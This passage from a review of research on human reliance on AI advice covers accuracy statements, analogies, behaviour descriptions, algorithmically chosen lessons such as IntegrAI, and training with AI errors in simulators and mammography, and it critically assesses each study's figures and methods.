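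She can still use the average to judge whether the system is generally better than she is. If it is, and she can't spot its mistakes, she should accept all of its advice. Accepting a random 80% of it because the system is right 80% of the time would give her 68 correct decisions out of 100 instead of 80, because she would reject 16 good recommendations along with four bad ones.

For the same reason, how often a user accepts the AI's advice is a poor measure of appropriate reliance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in 66.7% of cases and users who follow it in 66.7% of cases. Their final accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which advice they reject.

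### Explaining the figure with analogies

People might also fail to act on an accuracy figure because they don't understand it. He and colleagues tested this with loan applications and an AI that was 75% accurate. They compared people who were told nothing about the system with people who saw its accuracy, and tried to clarify the figure with analogies to familiar things. The first study assigned each of its 281 participants to one condition. In the second, 248 people each saw analogies from several subject areas, in case some people in the first study had disliked or not understood the one they were given.

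Analogies did not lead to more appropriate reliance in either study, even among people who were less comfortable with numbers. Analogies that worked as explanations had a limited effect on reported trust, but did not improve reliance or performance. He and colleagues conclude that poor understanding of the accuracy figure is not the main reason people reject good advice. They suspect that people reject it because they overestimate their own ability at the task. The speed-dating experiment fits this idea, since participants followed the model more after seeing their own score beside its score.

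However, the system's 75% accuracy may have limited the analogies' effect. In Yin's experiment, stating an accuracy of 70% had no more effect than giving no figure, so explaining 75% more clearly may not have given people much reason to change their behaviour. An analogy for 95% accuracy would be a stronger test.

He and colleagues had some reason for optimism about analogies, because familiar comparisons, such as likening a treatment to a car alarm's protection against theft, had helped people solve medical problems. But they also describe an experiment in which Barilli and colleagues used analogies to explain risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 900. On a seven-point scale, perceived risk fell from 3.5 to 2.5 for the first and from 3.1 to 2.1 for the second. People worried less about both risks but were no better at telling them apart, which resembles a general shift in reliance. A later study of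 analogies in AI explanations, by He, Balayn and colleagues (2024), also found no quantitative evidence that they helped, although participants' comments suggested that good analogies might.

### Preparing people for an imperfect assistant

An introduction can also aim to prevent disappointment. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested three short designs for this purpose. Their scheduling assistant highlighted email sentences that looked like meeting requests, and users could click a highlight to add the meeting to a calendar. People in a pretest expected it to be about 75% accurate, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to ensure that it would disappoint.

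- The accuracy indicator was a half-filled gauge with the figure 50% and a sentence of explanation.
- The examples showed four sentences with the assistant's verdict on each, including one request that it arguably misjudged.
- The control was a slider between fewer detections, with some requests missed, and more detections, with some false alarms.

In a first study, 150 people saw one or more of these designs after a short demonstration (the analysis covers the 116 who passed an attention check). Each design had its intended effect. People who saw the examples reported better understanding, and people who used the slider felt more in control. People who saw the gauge, which showed a figure of 50%, expected accuracy of about 68%, compared with 79% among people who hadn't seen it.

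The second study recruited 400 people, of whom 325 passed the attention checks, and had them process 20 emails with the assistant. The assistant came in two versions, both 50% accurate. The first highlighted 13 emails, five of them correctly, and missed two genuine requests. The second highlighted seven, also five of them correctly, and missed eight. Users estimated the first version's accuracy at about 71% and the second's at about 58%.

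Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the gap to the effort each kind of error causes. Users can easily ignore a false highlight, but a missed request means reading more closely and scheduling the meeting by hand. This is plausible, but judging by the counts, users of the second version also had 13 genuine requests to deal with, while users of the first had only seven. Some of the dissatisfaction may have come from handling the extra requests.

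The introductory designs raised satisfaction and acceptance among users of the less popular version. Acceptance combined users' willingness to use and recommend the assistant with their ratings of how helpful or annoying it was; it did not measure whether they accepted individual pieces of advice. It averaged 5.23 out of 7 among people who had seen one design and 4.56 among those who had seen none (p < 0.05). Satisfaction averaged 4.43 and 3.86, respectively (p = 0.05). The designs made no detectable difference among users of the other version, which had roughly met expectations.

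People who had seen a design handled the emails no more accurately and no faster than people who had not, whichever version of the assistant they used. They had looked at the design for an average of 15 seconds, which is perhaps enough to reduce disappointment but not to learn where the assistant failed. The slider had the clearest effect on acceptance, but the researchers had assigned people to the two versions at random, so the slider apparently gave people a feeling of control without changing how the assistant performed.

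An introduction can therefore improve user satisfaction without making reliance more appropriate. A company that judged its onboarding by satisfaction scores would have considered these designs successful.

### Descriptions of known failures

Developers who know where a system fails can tell its users. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, use the term "behaviour description" for a statement of how an AI performs on a recognisable subgroup of cases. They recruited 225 crowd workers to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers and 25 saw both the answers and behaviour descriptions. The results leave out 16 people, most of whom failed an attention check.

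The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide where it would fail. Each person judged 30 cases. The AI made one mistake across 20 of them and seven across the other ten, which came from two error regions. In the review task, the regions were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two species of wren and two species of woodpecker that are easily confused. The descriptions were blunt, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

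The descriptions also appeared on screen beside the cases they applied to, so users didn't have to remember them or recognise the error region for themselves. Users would have to do both if the same facts were listed in an introduction, so the effect would probably be smaller. Cabrera and colleagues mention the option of showing descriptions only during training, but they didn't test it.

| Task | Overall accuracy with AI and descriptions | Cases where the AI was nearly always right | Cases in the error regions |
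|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Higher than without AI (p < 0.001) | Higher than without AI, with or without descriptions | No significant differences |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | Higher than without AI, with or without descriptions | No significant differences |
| Birds | Higher than without AI (p = 0.048) | Higher than without AI, with or without descriptions | Woodpeckers: higher than with AI alone. Wrens: no significant difference |

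Overall accuracy was never significantly higher with descriptions than with the AI alone, the most important comparison for onboarding. Cabrera and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to people accepting more correct advice on the 20 ordinary cases, perhaps because knowing that errors were confined to certain groups made the AI seem dependable elsewhere. The averages are consistent with this, but people who had the AI without descriptions also did better on those cases than people without AI, and the paper reports no significant difference between the two groups with AI. With about 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

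Evidence that descriptions helped people reject wrong advice comes only from the woodpecker task. People could tell the two species apart without help, did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answers without a description, and recovered when a description warned them that the AI confused the two. With the satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate on their own and corrected many of the AI's errors without prompting, so they had little to gain from a warning.

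The hotel reviews are the most puzzling case. Accepting all of the AI's advice would have given 22 right answers out of 30. Reversing its answer in both error regions and accepting the rest would have given 26. This required no knowledge of hotels, because in a yes/no task, reversing the answers of an AI that is right 20% of the time gives the right answer 80% of the time. Yet participants averaged fewer than 22 even with the descriptions. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to override the AI when they knew it was probably wrong. Participants may have been reluctant to give an answer they couldn't justify from the review itself. An explicit instruction to choose the opposite answer might have worked better than a percentage, at least where the AI is wrong more often than right.

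In the review task, people with descriptions showed some signs of learning. They began at about the same accuracy as people with the AI alone and improved by about 0.6 percentage points per case. Their ratings of the AI's helpfulness and of their trust in it did not differ significantly from those of people without descriptions.

### Language models

An accuracy figure for a loan model refers to one task, but a chatbot might both draft a contract and explain a blood test, and a single percentage for both would mean very little. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this versatility can create an impression of universal competence and hide weaknesses in particular fields. A useful statement about a language model would therefore have to specify the kind of question, which makes it more like a behaviour description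 than an average.

Another option is to give a figure for each case, which provides information that an average lacks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several displays on difficult visual puzzles, including the AI's predicted probabilities and explanations written by a language model. People who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 16.2% for people who saw explanations. They also agreed with fewer of its right predictions (75.8% against 84.2%). The study did not test these differences for significance, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. Accuracy was 53.5% to 60.5% with the displays and 24.6% without AI. People saw the probabilities while using the AI, so the experiment can't show what an introduction would achieve.

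### When only the description changes

Framing is the effect of how someone describes a system, separate from how the system behaves. Yin's first experiment is a clean test of it, because people followed identical predictions more or less often depending on the accuracy figure they read. The figures came from four models the researchers had built, which scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 other speed daters. The researchers then chose 40 cases on which all four models gave the same answers, so "95%" was true of the model but misleading about the cases people saw.

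Sellers of AI systems can easily do the same thing, deliberately or not, because they usually choose the data on which they measure accuracy, and a buyer's cases may be harder or different. In the experiments, a feedback screen reduced the influence of the stated figure, but many workplaces have nothing like it, and users may not find out for months, if ever, whether the advice was right. A buyer could protect users by testing the system on a sample of the organisation's own cases and putting that result in the introduction instead of the seller's figure.

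Descriptions that contain no numbers may also affect reliance, though not necessarily in a predictable direction. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that presenting the models as companions affected which mental capacities people thought they had, but it describes the effects on reliance as "nuanced".

Companies also have a commercial reason to admit that their systems make mistakes. *Set the right expectations*, a design guide from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), recommends being open about a system's limitations, partly because users who don't over-trust a product are less likely to be disappointed and may use it more in the long term. Companies have less reason to explain which mistakes their systems make, since the scheduling assistant's users became more satisfied without learning anything that improved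 their decisions.

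## Lessons built from selected examples

A few well-chosen examples may be better than hand-written descriptions of failures at teaching users to recognise the kinds of cases an AI gets wrong. Such descriptions also require someone who already knows the AI's weaknesses. Researchers have therefore tried using algorithms to choose the examples. Some algorithms pick cases that reveal how the AI reaches its answers, and others pick cases that should improve users' decisions.

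### Examples that show how an AI works

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, built tutorials around a support vector machine that told genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 86.3% accuracy. Crowd workers had written the fakes by imagining a stay in Chicago. The classifier had learned a clue that few people would think of on their own. It treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake, because people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of describing particular places.

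Lai and colleagues compared ways of training people to tell genuine reviews from fake ones. In the example-based tutorials, participants judged ten reviews. After each one, they saw the right answer, the classifier's answer and the ten words that had influenced the classifier most, coloured by whether they pointed to a genuine or a fake review. The ten reviews were chosen at random, with SP-LIME or with spaced repetition. SP-LIME picks reviews that together contain as many of the classifier's important words as possible. Spaced repetition is the practice of returning to material after a gap, so this method counted a word only if it appeared in two examples at least three places apart. Other participants read guidelines taken from scientific papers (for instance, that fake reviews contain more superlatives), got both guidelines and spaced examples, or had no training.

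In the first experiment, 480 crowd workers in these six groups each judged 20 new reviews without AI. Accuracy was around 60% after the tutorials. Only the random examples (p = 0.007) and the guidelines (p = 0.018) were significantly better than no training, and no tutorial was significantly better than another. Since the groups were equal in size, the smallest p-value belongs to the largest gain, so the random examples improved accuracy more than the chosen ones did. Participants still rated the random examples as less useful than the guidelines.

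This result is about learning a task, not learning where an AI fails. The classifier had judged all ten tutorial reviews correctly, partly because they came from its training data, so nobody saw it make a mistake. New reviews might not have included a mistake either, since an AI that is right 86.3% of the time will get ten random cases all right about 23% of the time. A trainer who wants users to see errors therefore has to choose examples that contain them.

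Two further experiments, again with 480 people each, added help during the test. In one, everyone took the tutorial with guidelines and spaced examples, so the tutorial's effect can't be isolated. Accuracy rose above 70% when the influential words were coloured, and adding the classifier's verdict brought no significant further gain. People who saw the verdicts would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of them. In the other experiment, participants saw highlighted words but no verdict, and those who had taken a tutorial were more accurate than those who had not (p < 0.001). Highlighting words chosen by the simple classifier helped more than highlighting those chosen by BERT, a neural network, although BERT was the more accurate classifier (90.9%). Lai and colleagues judged the tutorials mainly by accuracy, which doesn't separate skill at spotting fakes from skill at judging the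 classifier's advice.

Their interviews suggest why the gains were small. Sixteen graduate students thought aloud as they worked, and seven of the 12 who had seen chosen examples simply matched words they had memorised. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 were confused about why particular words counted as signs. Someone who knows only that "Chicago" suggests a fake will misjudge a genuine review that compares a New York hotel with one in Chicago, and won't notice when the classifier makes the same mistake.

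### How one example might change many decisions

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, start from the user instead of the AI. They cite an earlier experiment in which Chandrasekaran and colleagues used seven hand-picked examples to make crowd workers better at detecting an AI's failures. To automate the selection of examples, Mozannar and colleagues needed a theory of how seeing an example affects a person.

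Their theory assumes that a user first decides whether to hand a case to the AI. New users follow a prior rule, such as handing over any case in which they think their own chance of error is at least as high as the AI's error rate. An example then replaces this rule, but only for similar cases:

r(z) = the vote of all examples i for which K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ, if there are any

r(z) = g₀(z), otherwise

Here r(z) is the decision to hand case z to the AI or keep it, K measures how similar two cases are, γᵢ is the similarity a case must exceed for lesson i to apply, and g₀ is the user's prior rule. Suppose a user has seen the AI fail on a question about a film and succeed on one about a musician. She then gets a question about a film musical, which has a similarity of 0.8 to the first example and 0.6 to the second, both above the thresholds. The examples are weighted by similarity, so the AI's failure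 counts for more and she answers the question herself. A question about chemistry resembles neither example, so she follows her prior rule.

With this theory, an algorithm can calculate how many mistakes a user would make after any set of lessons. It builds a set by repeatedly adding the example and threshold that remove the most mistakes. It can also require that all the cases a lesson covers call for the same action. Mozannar and colleagues prove that under this requirement, the chosen set removes at least 63% (1 − 1/e) as many mistakes as the best possible set of the same size.

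The proof applies only to a learner who behaves exactly as the theory assumes. In a simulation of such a learner sorting small photographs, four examples raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%. Perfect decisions about when to trust the AI would have given 97.9%.

### Half of the learners found the pattern

Real learners did less well. Mozannar and colleagues recruited 150 crowd workers, in three groups of 50, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers sorted the passages into 11 topics, such as soccer, politics and music, and simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Real systems' errors rarely follow such a clear pattern. The researchers had first examined a real model and found only a few small error regions.

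Participants in the main group worked through nine examples, each from a different topic. For each one, they answered a question, then saw the right answer and the AI's answer. They then saw two contrasting cases, one just inside the region the lesson covered and one just outside it, with a list of words typical of that region. Last, they wrote a rule in their own words, and they could consult their rules during the test. A second group saw examples chosen with LIME, the explanation method behind SP-LIME, and also wrote rules, but saw neither the contrasting cases nor the word lists. A third group had no lessons.

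The AI's errors depended on the topic, so the researchers could check whether each written rule was correct. In the main group, 25 of 50 people identified the topics correctly, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group (p = 0.02). Another 14 people in the main group wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant.

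The advantage over LIME can't be attributed to the choice of examples, because the presentation also differed. The experiment also didn't test examples chosen to fit each user, since the algorithm had no information about participants' prior rule or where they made mistakes. In simulations, omitting the prior rule had worsened decisions only slightly, but omitting information about where users made mistakes had roughly doubled the shortfall from perfect decisions.

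Test scores measured how closely the words of an answer matched the right one. People without lessons scored 57.6%, and people with lessons scored hardly more, at 58.2%. Those who wrote correct rules scored 62.8%, and those who didn't scored 53.5%. This gap may overstate how much writing a correct rule helps, since people who can work out the rule are probably also more careful or better at the questions.

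Even people with correct rules often failed to apply them. The AI answered seven of the 15 test questions correctly, and the published averages imply that these people handed it about 61% of the questions it got right and 47% of those it got wrong. Following their own rules consistently would have brought those figures close to 100% and 0%. The untaught group handed over about 61% and 39%, so it over-relied less than the people with lessons. But the comparison is biased against the lessons, because only untaught participants could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to accept it. On the questions they answered themselves, taught participants scored higher than untaught ones (67.6% against 57.6%).

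### How IntegrAI finds and describes its lessons

If half of the learners can't describe the pattern, the trainer can describe it for them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated this with an algorithm called IntegrAI, which first needs data on how people decide with and without the AI. In one task, 25 participants looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs, both with the AI and without it. Their decisions covered 400 images, and a statistical model trained on them predicted what people would do with the rest. The lessons therefore corrected an average user's habits rather than each learner's.

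IntegrAI then looks for regions, meaning groups of similar cases, where the user's habit loses accuracy. It converts each image or question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that cases with similar content lie close together. A region is a neighbourhood in this space with a rule attached, either "use the AI" or "ignore it". Its value is the gain:

G(N, R̂, R₀) = Σ [ℓ(yᵢ, H(R₀)ᵢ) − ℓ(yᵢ, H(R̂)ᵢ)], summed over all cases i in region N

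R₀ is the user's habit and R̂ is the new rule. H(R₀)ᵢ and H(R̂)ᵢ are the decisions a person would make on case i by following the habit and the rule, respectively. The right answer is yᵢ, and the loss ℓ is 0 for a right decision and 1 for a wrong one. The gain is the number of mistakes people make out of habit minus the number they would make by following the rule.

Suppose a region contains 100 night-time photographs. By habit, people use the AI's answer for 20 of them and get 18 right, then judge the other 80 themselves and get 50 right, for 68 correct decisions. If the AI is right about 85 of the 100, the rule "use the AI" gains 17 correct decisions. If people already followed the AI almost every time, the same rule would gain almost nothing. Some of IntegrAI's regions are therefore places where the AI does well but people don't trust it enough, rather than places where it makes errors.

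The algorithm adds one region at a time. Each region must provide a minimum gain, be neither too small nor too large, and contain cases that mostly call for the same action. The cases must not come from the AI's training data, or its accuracy will look too high. This same problem kept errors out of the hotel-review tutorials.

A language model then writes a description from short captions of 15 cases inside the region and five outside. IntegrAI tests the description by looking for two counterexamples, the case outside the region that fits it best and the case inside that fits it worst. It gives both to the language model, asks for a new description and repeats the process. For a region of empty highways at night, the first description included the highway, the darkness and the weather but not the absence of cars. One counterexample was a city street full of cars, and after two rounds the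 description specified an uncongested highway.

Each region becomes one lesson. The learner judges an example with the AI's answer on screen and finds out whether she and the AI were right. She then sees the region's description, the recommended action, how accurate people and the AI are in that region, and a gallery of further cases. At the end, she repeats every lesson she answered incorrectly.

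### The human-AI card

Before the lessons, participants did some practice cases without the AI and read a human-AI card, a one-page summary of the system. The card lists the AI's inputs and outputs, its training data, its training objective, and the average accuracy of both the AI and people. It also gives the AI's accuracy for subgroups where it does better or worse than usual.

The traffic-light card listed the AI's accuracy as 78% and people's as 72%. The AI was right for 90% of images with more than five traffic lights, 62% of those with one to four and 86% of those with none. Users can't apply these three figures directly, because anyone who knew how many lights an image contained wouldn't need the AI. The figures help only if a user works backwards from them to how often each of the AI's answers is right. About half of the images contained a light, so the card's figures imply that the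 AI was right roughly 83% of the time when it reported a light and 74% of the time when it reported none. A user who worked this out would double-check the AI when it reported no light, but few people are likely to do that calculation from a table. Other entries, such as 75% for daytime or overcast weather, were so close to the average that they gave users little reason to act differently.

### The traffic-light study

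Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks with crowd workers. All the workers read the card, whether or not they took lessons. Some also saw live recommendations, which showed IntegrAI's rule beside any case in one of its regions.

| Condition | Traffic lights, correct answers | Exam questions, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
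| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with AI and recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI and simpler lessons | 80.4% | Not tested |

In the traffic-light study, each group had 50 people, who judged 20 images per condition. The AI was Faster R-CNN, an object detector from 2015, which drew a box around any light it found and gave a confidence score. People who had taken the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who had only the card (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 9 points for the difference. Both groups had read the card, so the difference estimates what the lessons added, and the effect of the card itself remains unknown.

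A general shift in reliance can't explain a gain this large. People and the AI were about equally accurate, so switching to the AI's answers at random more often would have left accuracy near 79%. Participants must have become better either at knowing when to follow the AI or at finding traffic lights in blurred photographs. The hotel-review tutorials improved people's accuracy with no AI present, so practice with feedback could have made participants better at finding traffic lights. Testing the trained participants without the AI would have shown which skill improved, but the study didn't include that test.

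The simpler lessons were meant to rule out practice alone as the explanation. They consisted only of prediction and feedback, with examples from DOMINO, an existing algorithm that groups an AI's errors. People who took them scored 80.4%, which was not significantly above the group without lessons. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the task was not the whole explanation. However, they compared each kind of lesson only with no lessons. People who took the full lessons scored 2.2 points higher than those who took the simpler ones, with an interval from about −2 to 6, so the two kinds may have been equally good. The lessons also differed both in their examples and in whether participants saw a rule, so even a clear difference in scores would not have shown which of these mattered.

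Some of the gain may also be due to the comparison group scoring low by chance. Its 77.2% was below its own accuracy without the AI and below the result for any other condition. The people who had taken the lessons scored 79.9% on the images they judged with recommendations on screen, which was not significantly better than the comparison group's score. Either the recommendations cancelled much of what the lessons had taught, or the 82.6% was slightly high by chance.

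The rules are another reason for doubt. One of the ten described "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits nearly any photograph taken from a car. Several others were almost interchangeable with it, and some listed traffic lights among the contents, although traffic lights were what participants were trying to find. In a separate test, the researchers planted regions in a set of road images, and the regions IntegrAI found matched them hardly better than chance (0.02 on an index where 0 means chance and 1 a perfect match). If participants did learn when to trust the detector, they more likely learned it from the examples, the galleries or the accuracy figures than from the rules.

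The study measured reliance by how often people pressed the "Use AI Answer" button, which they did for 25.5% of images with lessons and 16.5% without. They were told to press it only if the AI had helped, not if they had reached the same answer themselves, so these figures leave out agreement that people didn't credit to the AI. The figures also combine right and wrong advice, so they can't be used to measure over-reliance or under-reliance.

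### The exam-question study

The second task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large exam dataset covering subjects from marketing to anatomy. The AI, GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), gave an answer with a one-sentence explanation. Mozannar and colleagues picked five subjects where it did especially well, five where it did especially badly and four in between, so there were real differences to learn. The descriptions were also much clearer than those for the road images. For example, one region was mathematical problems and another was questions about US politics and history.

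Yet the lessons had no detectable effect. People got 74.4% of the questions right with the lessons and 75.0% without them. The interval around this difference runs from about −5 to 4 points, so a gain as large as the one in the traffic-light study is unlikely.

Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons. The AI was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so ignoring it would rarely have helped. Its explanations also sometimes included a warning that the question could not be answered from the information given, and everyone saw these warnings, with or without lessons. Both are plausible, but the study did not test them.

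People who saw recommendations but had no lessons scored 69.8%, about five points below the group with neither, though the difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.10). They also took six seconds longer per question and pressed the button less often (34.2% against 40.0%). Perhaps some followed advice to ignore the AI and relied on their own weaker knowledge. Accurate rules about where an AI is unreliable could do harm in this way if they don't account for how reliable the user is.

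### Why the lessons failed with a language model

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other explanations of this null result: GPT-3.5 might have had no error regions worth teaching, IntegrAI might have failed to find them, or accuracy might have been the wrong measure of success.

The study uses two quantities to decide whether a group of questions is worth a lesson. Coverage is the number of the AI's errors in the group divided by all its errors. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. A group qualifies if its error ratio is at least 0.5, meaning the AI gets at least one in three questions wrong. GPT-3.5 had teachable regions by this standard. Every mathematical subject in MMLU qualified, as did two health subjects that together accounted for 36.7%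 of its errors on health questions.

It is less clear whether they were worth acting on. At an error ratio of 0.5, a person who would otherwise accept every answer gains from ignoring the AI only if she can answer more than two-thirds of the questions correctly herself. The crowd workers in the exam-question study answered 52.8% correctly on their own across all subjects.

Stringham and colleagues then tested whether algorithms could rediscover the regions they already knew about. On the mathematics questions, IntegrAI scored at best 3.07 on their measure of how well a method recovered the known patterns (higher is better). Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored 4.47. They conclude that poor descriptions may have caused the null result. But results varied across datasets and models, and they ran IntegrAI without data on users' habits so that it would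 search only for the AI's failures. This made the comparison of search methods fair but removed the feature that distinguishes IntegrAI from the other methods.

Their last explanation is that accuracy may not reflect what people learned. A person may rightly decide not to use the AI for a question and then answer it wrong on her own. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people to predict whether the AI would succeed or fail on a question. Teaching people the failure patterns had a positive effect by this measure, although it had no measured effect on accuracy.

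This is encouraging evidence that people can learn the error regions of a language model and recognise them in new questions, but it doesn't show that they rely on the model appropriately. In the Wikipedia experiment, people had written the correct rules themselves and could read them on screen, yet they still let the AI answer nearly half of the questions it got wrong. Predicting errors also improves a decision only if the user has a better source of answers, such as her own knowledge, a colleague or a reference book. Workplaces often provide these, but crowd-work experiments seldom do, so the experiments may understate how much the lessons help.

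### How long a lesson stays true

The AI systems in the Mozannar and Lai experiments all date from 2023 or earlier. Stringham and colleagues included somewhat newer models in their search for error regions, and comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o suggests that a lesson can go out of date with the next version of a model. On a set of school mathematics problems grouped by skill, GPT-3.5 had an error ratio of at least 0.5 in five groups, which together contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one such group, which contained 11.2% of its errors.

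These percentages also limit what the lessons could achieve. A user who learned all five groups for GPT-3.5, rejected every answer in them and accepted the rest would still accept 62% of the AI's wrong answers. With GPT-4o, which has only one group to learn, the user would still accept 89%. A lower threshold would bring in more groups, but the AI would be right more often in the added groups, so users would have to reject more correct answers for each error they avoided.

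## Practice that shows users the AI's errors and their own

Practice with errors is meant to make users check an AI's advice, and it can work even if the errors follow no teachable pattern. The oldest experiments on such practice come from process control, where operators supervise mostly automated machinery.

### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses in a simulator

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system (the analysis leaves out one who ignored the instructions). When a part such as a valve failed, an automated aid raised the alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid's output by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading disappeared after ten seconds, so the log of clicks recorded how much they had checked.

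The students first learned to manage faults by hand, then trained with the aid on ten faults. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. The aid worked perfectly for one group. For the other, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter gave students feedback on which faults they had detected. The experiment therefore compares students who had experienced failures with students who had only been told that failures were possible.

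In the 100-minute test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among students who had experienced misses in training, 18.2% failed to notice the tenth fault before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 80% of those who had only received the warning (p < 0.01). These percentages imply about two of 11 students and eight of ten, so the groups were tiny, but the difference is very large. The students who had experienced misses had also checked more readings per minute while the aid was silent (19.1 compared with 14.4).

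The aid missed another fault soon afterwards, and this time the groups were nearly equal (18.2% and 22.2%). The warned group had apparently learned the same lesson from a single failure during the test. In a real control room, a missed fault can have serious consequences, so it is better for operators to experience that failure first in training.

At the end of the test, the aid detected a fault but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Training with missed faults affected neither this error rate nor how thoroughly students checked diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the relevant readings. An earlier experiment by the same research group, with 24 participants, found the reverse. Wrong diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them look at more readings when the aid reported no fault. Bahner and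 colleagues conclude that people judge each function of an aid separately, which would mean that training has to include failures of every main function.

Another simulator experiment tested 45 participants a week after training. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the aid later misdiagnosed a fault. Training also produced differences in trust between the groups, but these disappeared during the test.

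### Checking more without catching more

Exposure to errors can make people check more without making them better at catching errors. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used the same kind of simulator with 88 engineering students in four groups of 22. Only two of the four groups received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The early error came after training had ended, but its place in the sequence resembles that of an error met during practice.

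| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed the final wrong diagnosis, no early error | Followed the final wrong diagnosis, early error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 (two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The overall difference is significant in the test that Reichenbach and colleagues used (p < 0.03) but borderline in an exact test (p ≈ 0.05), which suits such small counts better. Nearly all of the difference comes from the half-hour sessions. After two hours, the groups differed by one person. These numbers are too small to show that the benefit fades, but they provide little evidence that it lasts.

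In the two-hour groups, where checking was measured, the early error had a lasting effect on how much students checked. Those who had encountered it looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others (p < 0.02), and took no longer to decide. Yet the two groups barely differed in how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

One reason is that people can look at the evidence without taking it in. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading needed to reject it. The researchers questioned them immediately afterwards and concluded that four of the five had not paid proper attention to what they saw. In an experiment by Bahner and colleagues, a fifth of the people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had also looked at all the evidence against it. Checking still mattered. Students who caught the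 error had looked at 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is true if preventing it means eliminating it, but the simulator results suggest that exposure to failures can at least reduce it when the later failure is of the same kind. Neither experiment measured under-reliance, so it is unknown whether exposure also made people reject correct diagnoses.

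### A flawless start in mammography

Practice can also go wrong by containing no AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for all of the first ten mammograms, which served as a training set, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

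| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. These figures give only an upper limit on over-reliance, because BI-RADS has several categories and a reader who gave a wrong rating had not necessarily chosen the AI's.

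The first ten cases, all of which the system got right, may be to blame. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that they served to establish the system's credibility. They also gave a very misleading picture of its accuracy. A system that is right 70% of the time, as this one was in the next 40 cases, would get ten random cases all right only about 3% of the time.

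However, the AI made no errors in the first ten cases for any reader. The experiment had no comparison group of radiologists who saw some errors in those cases, or who had no practice, before reading the same 40 mammograms. Without one, we can't tell whether the readers would have followed the wrong suggestions just as often without the flawless start. The experiment compared mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, so it also doesn't show how many of the 12 with wrong suggestions the readers would have misjudged without AI. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings.

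### First impressions and a debugging exercise

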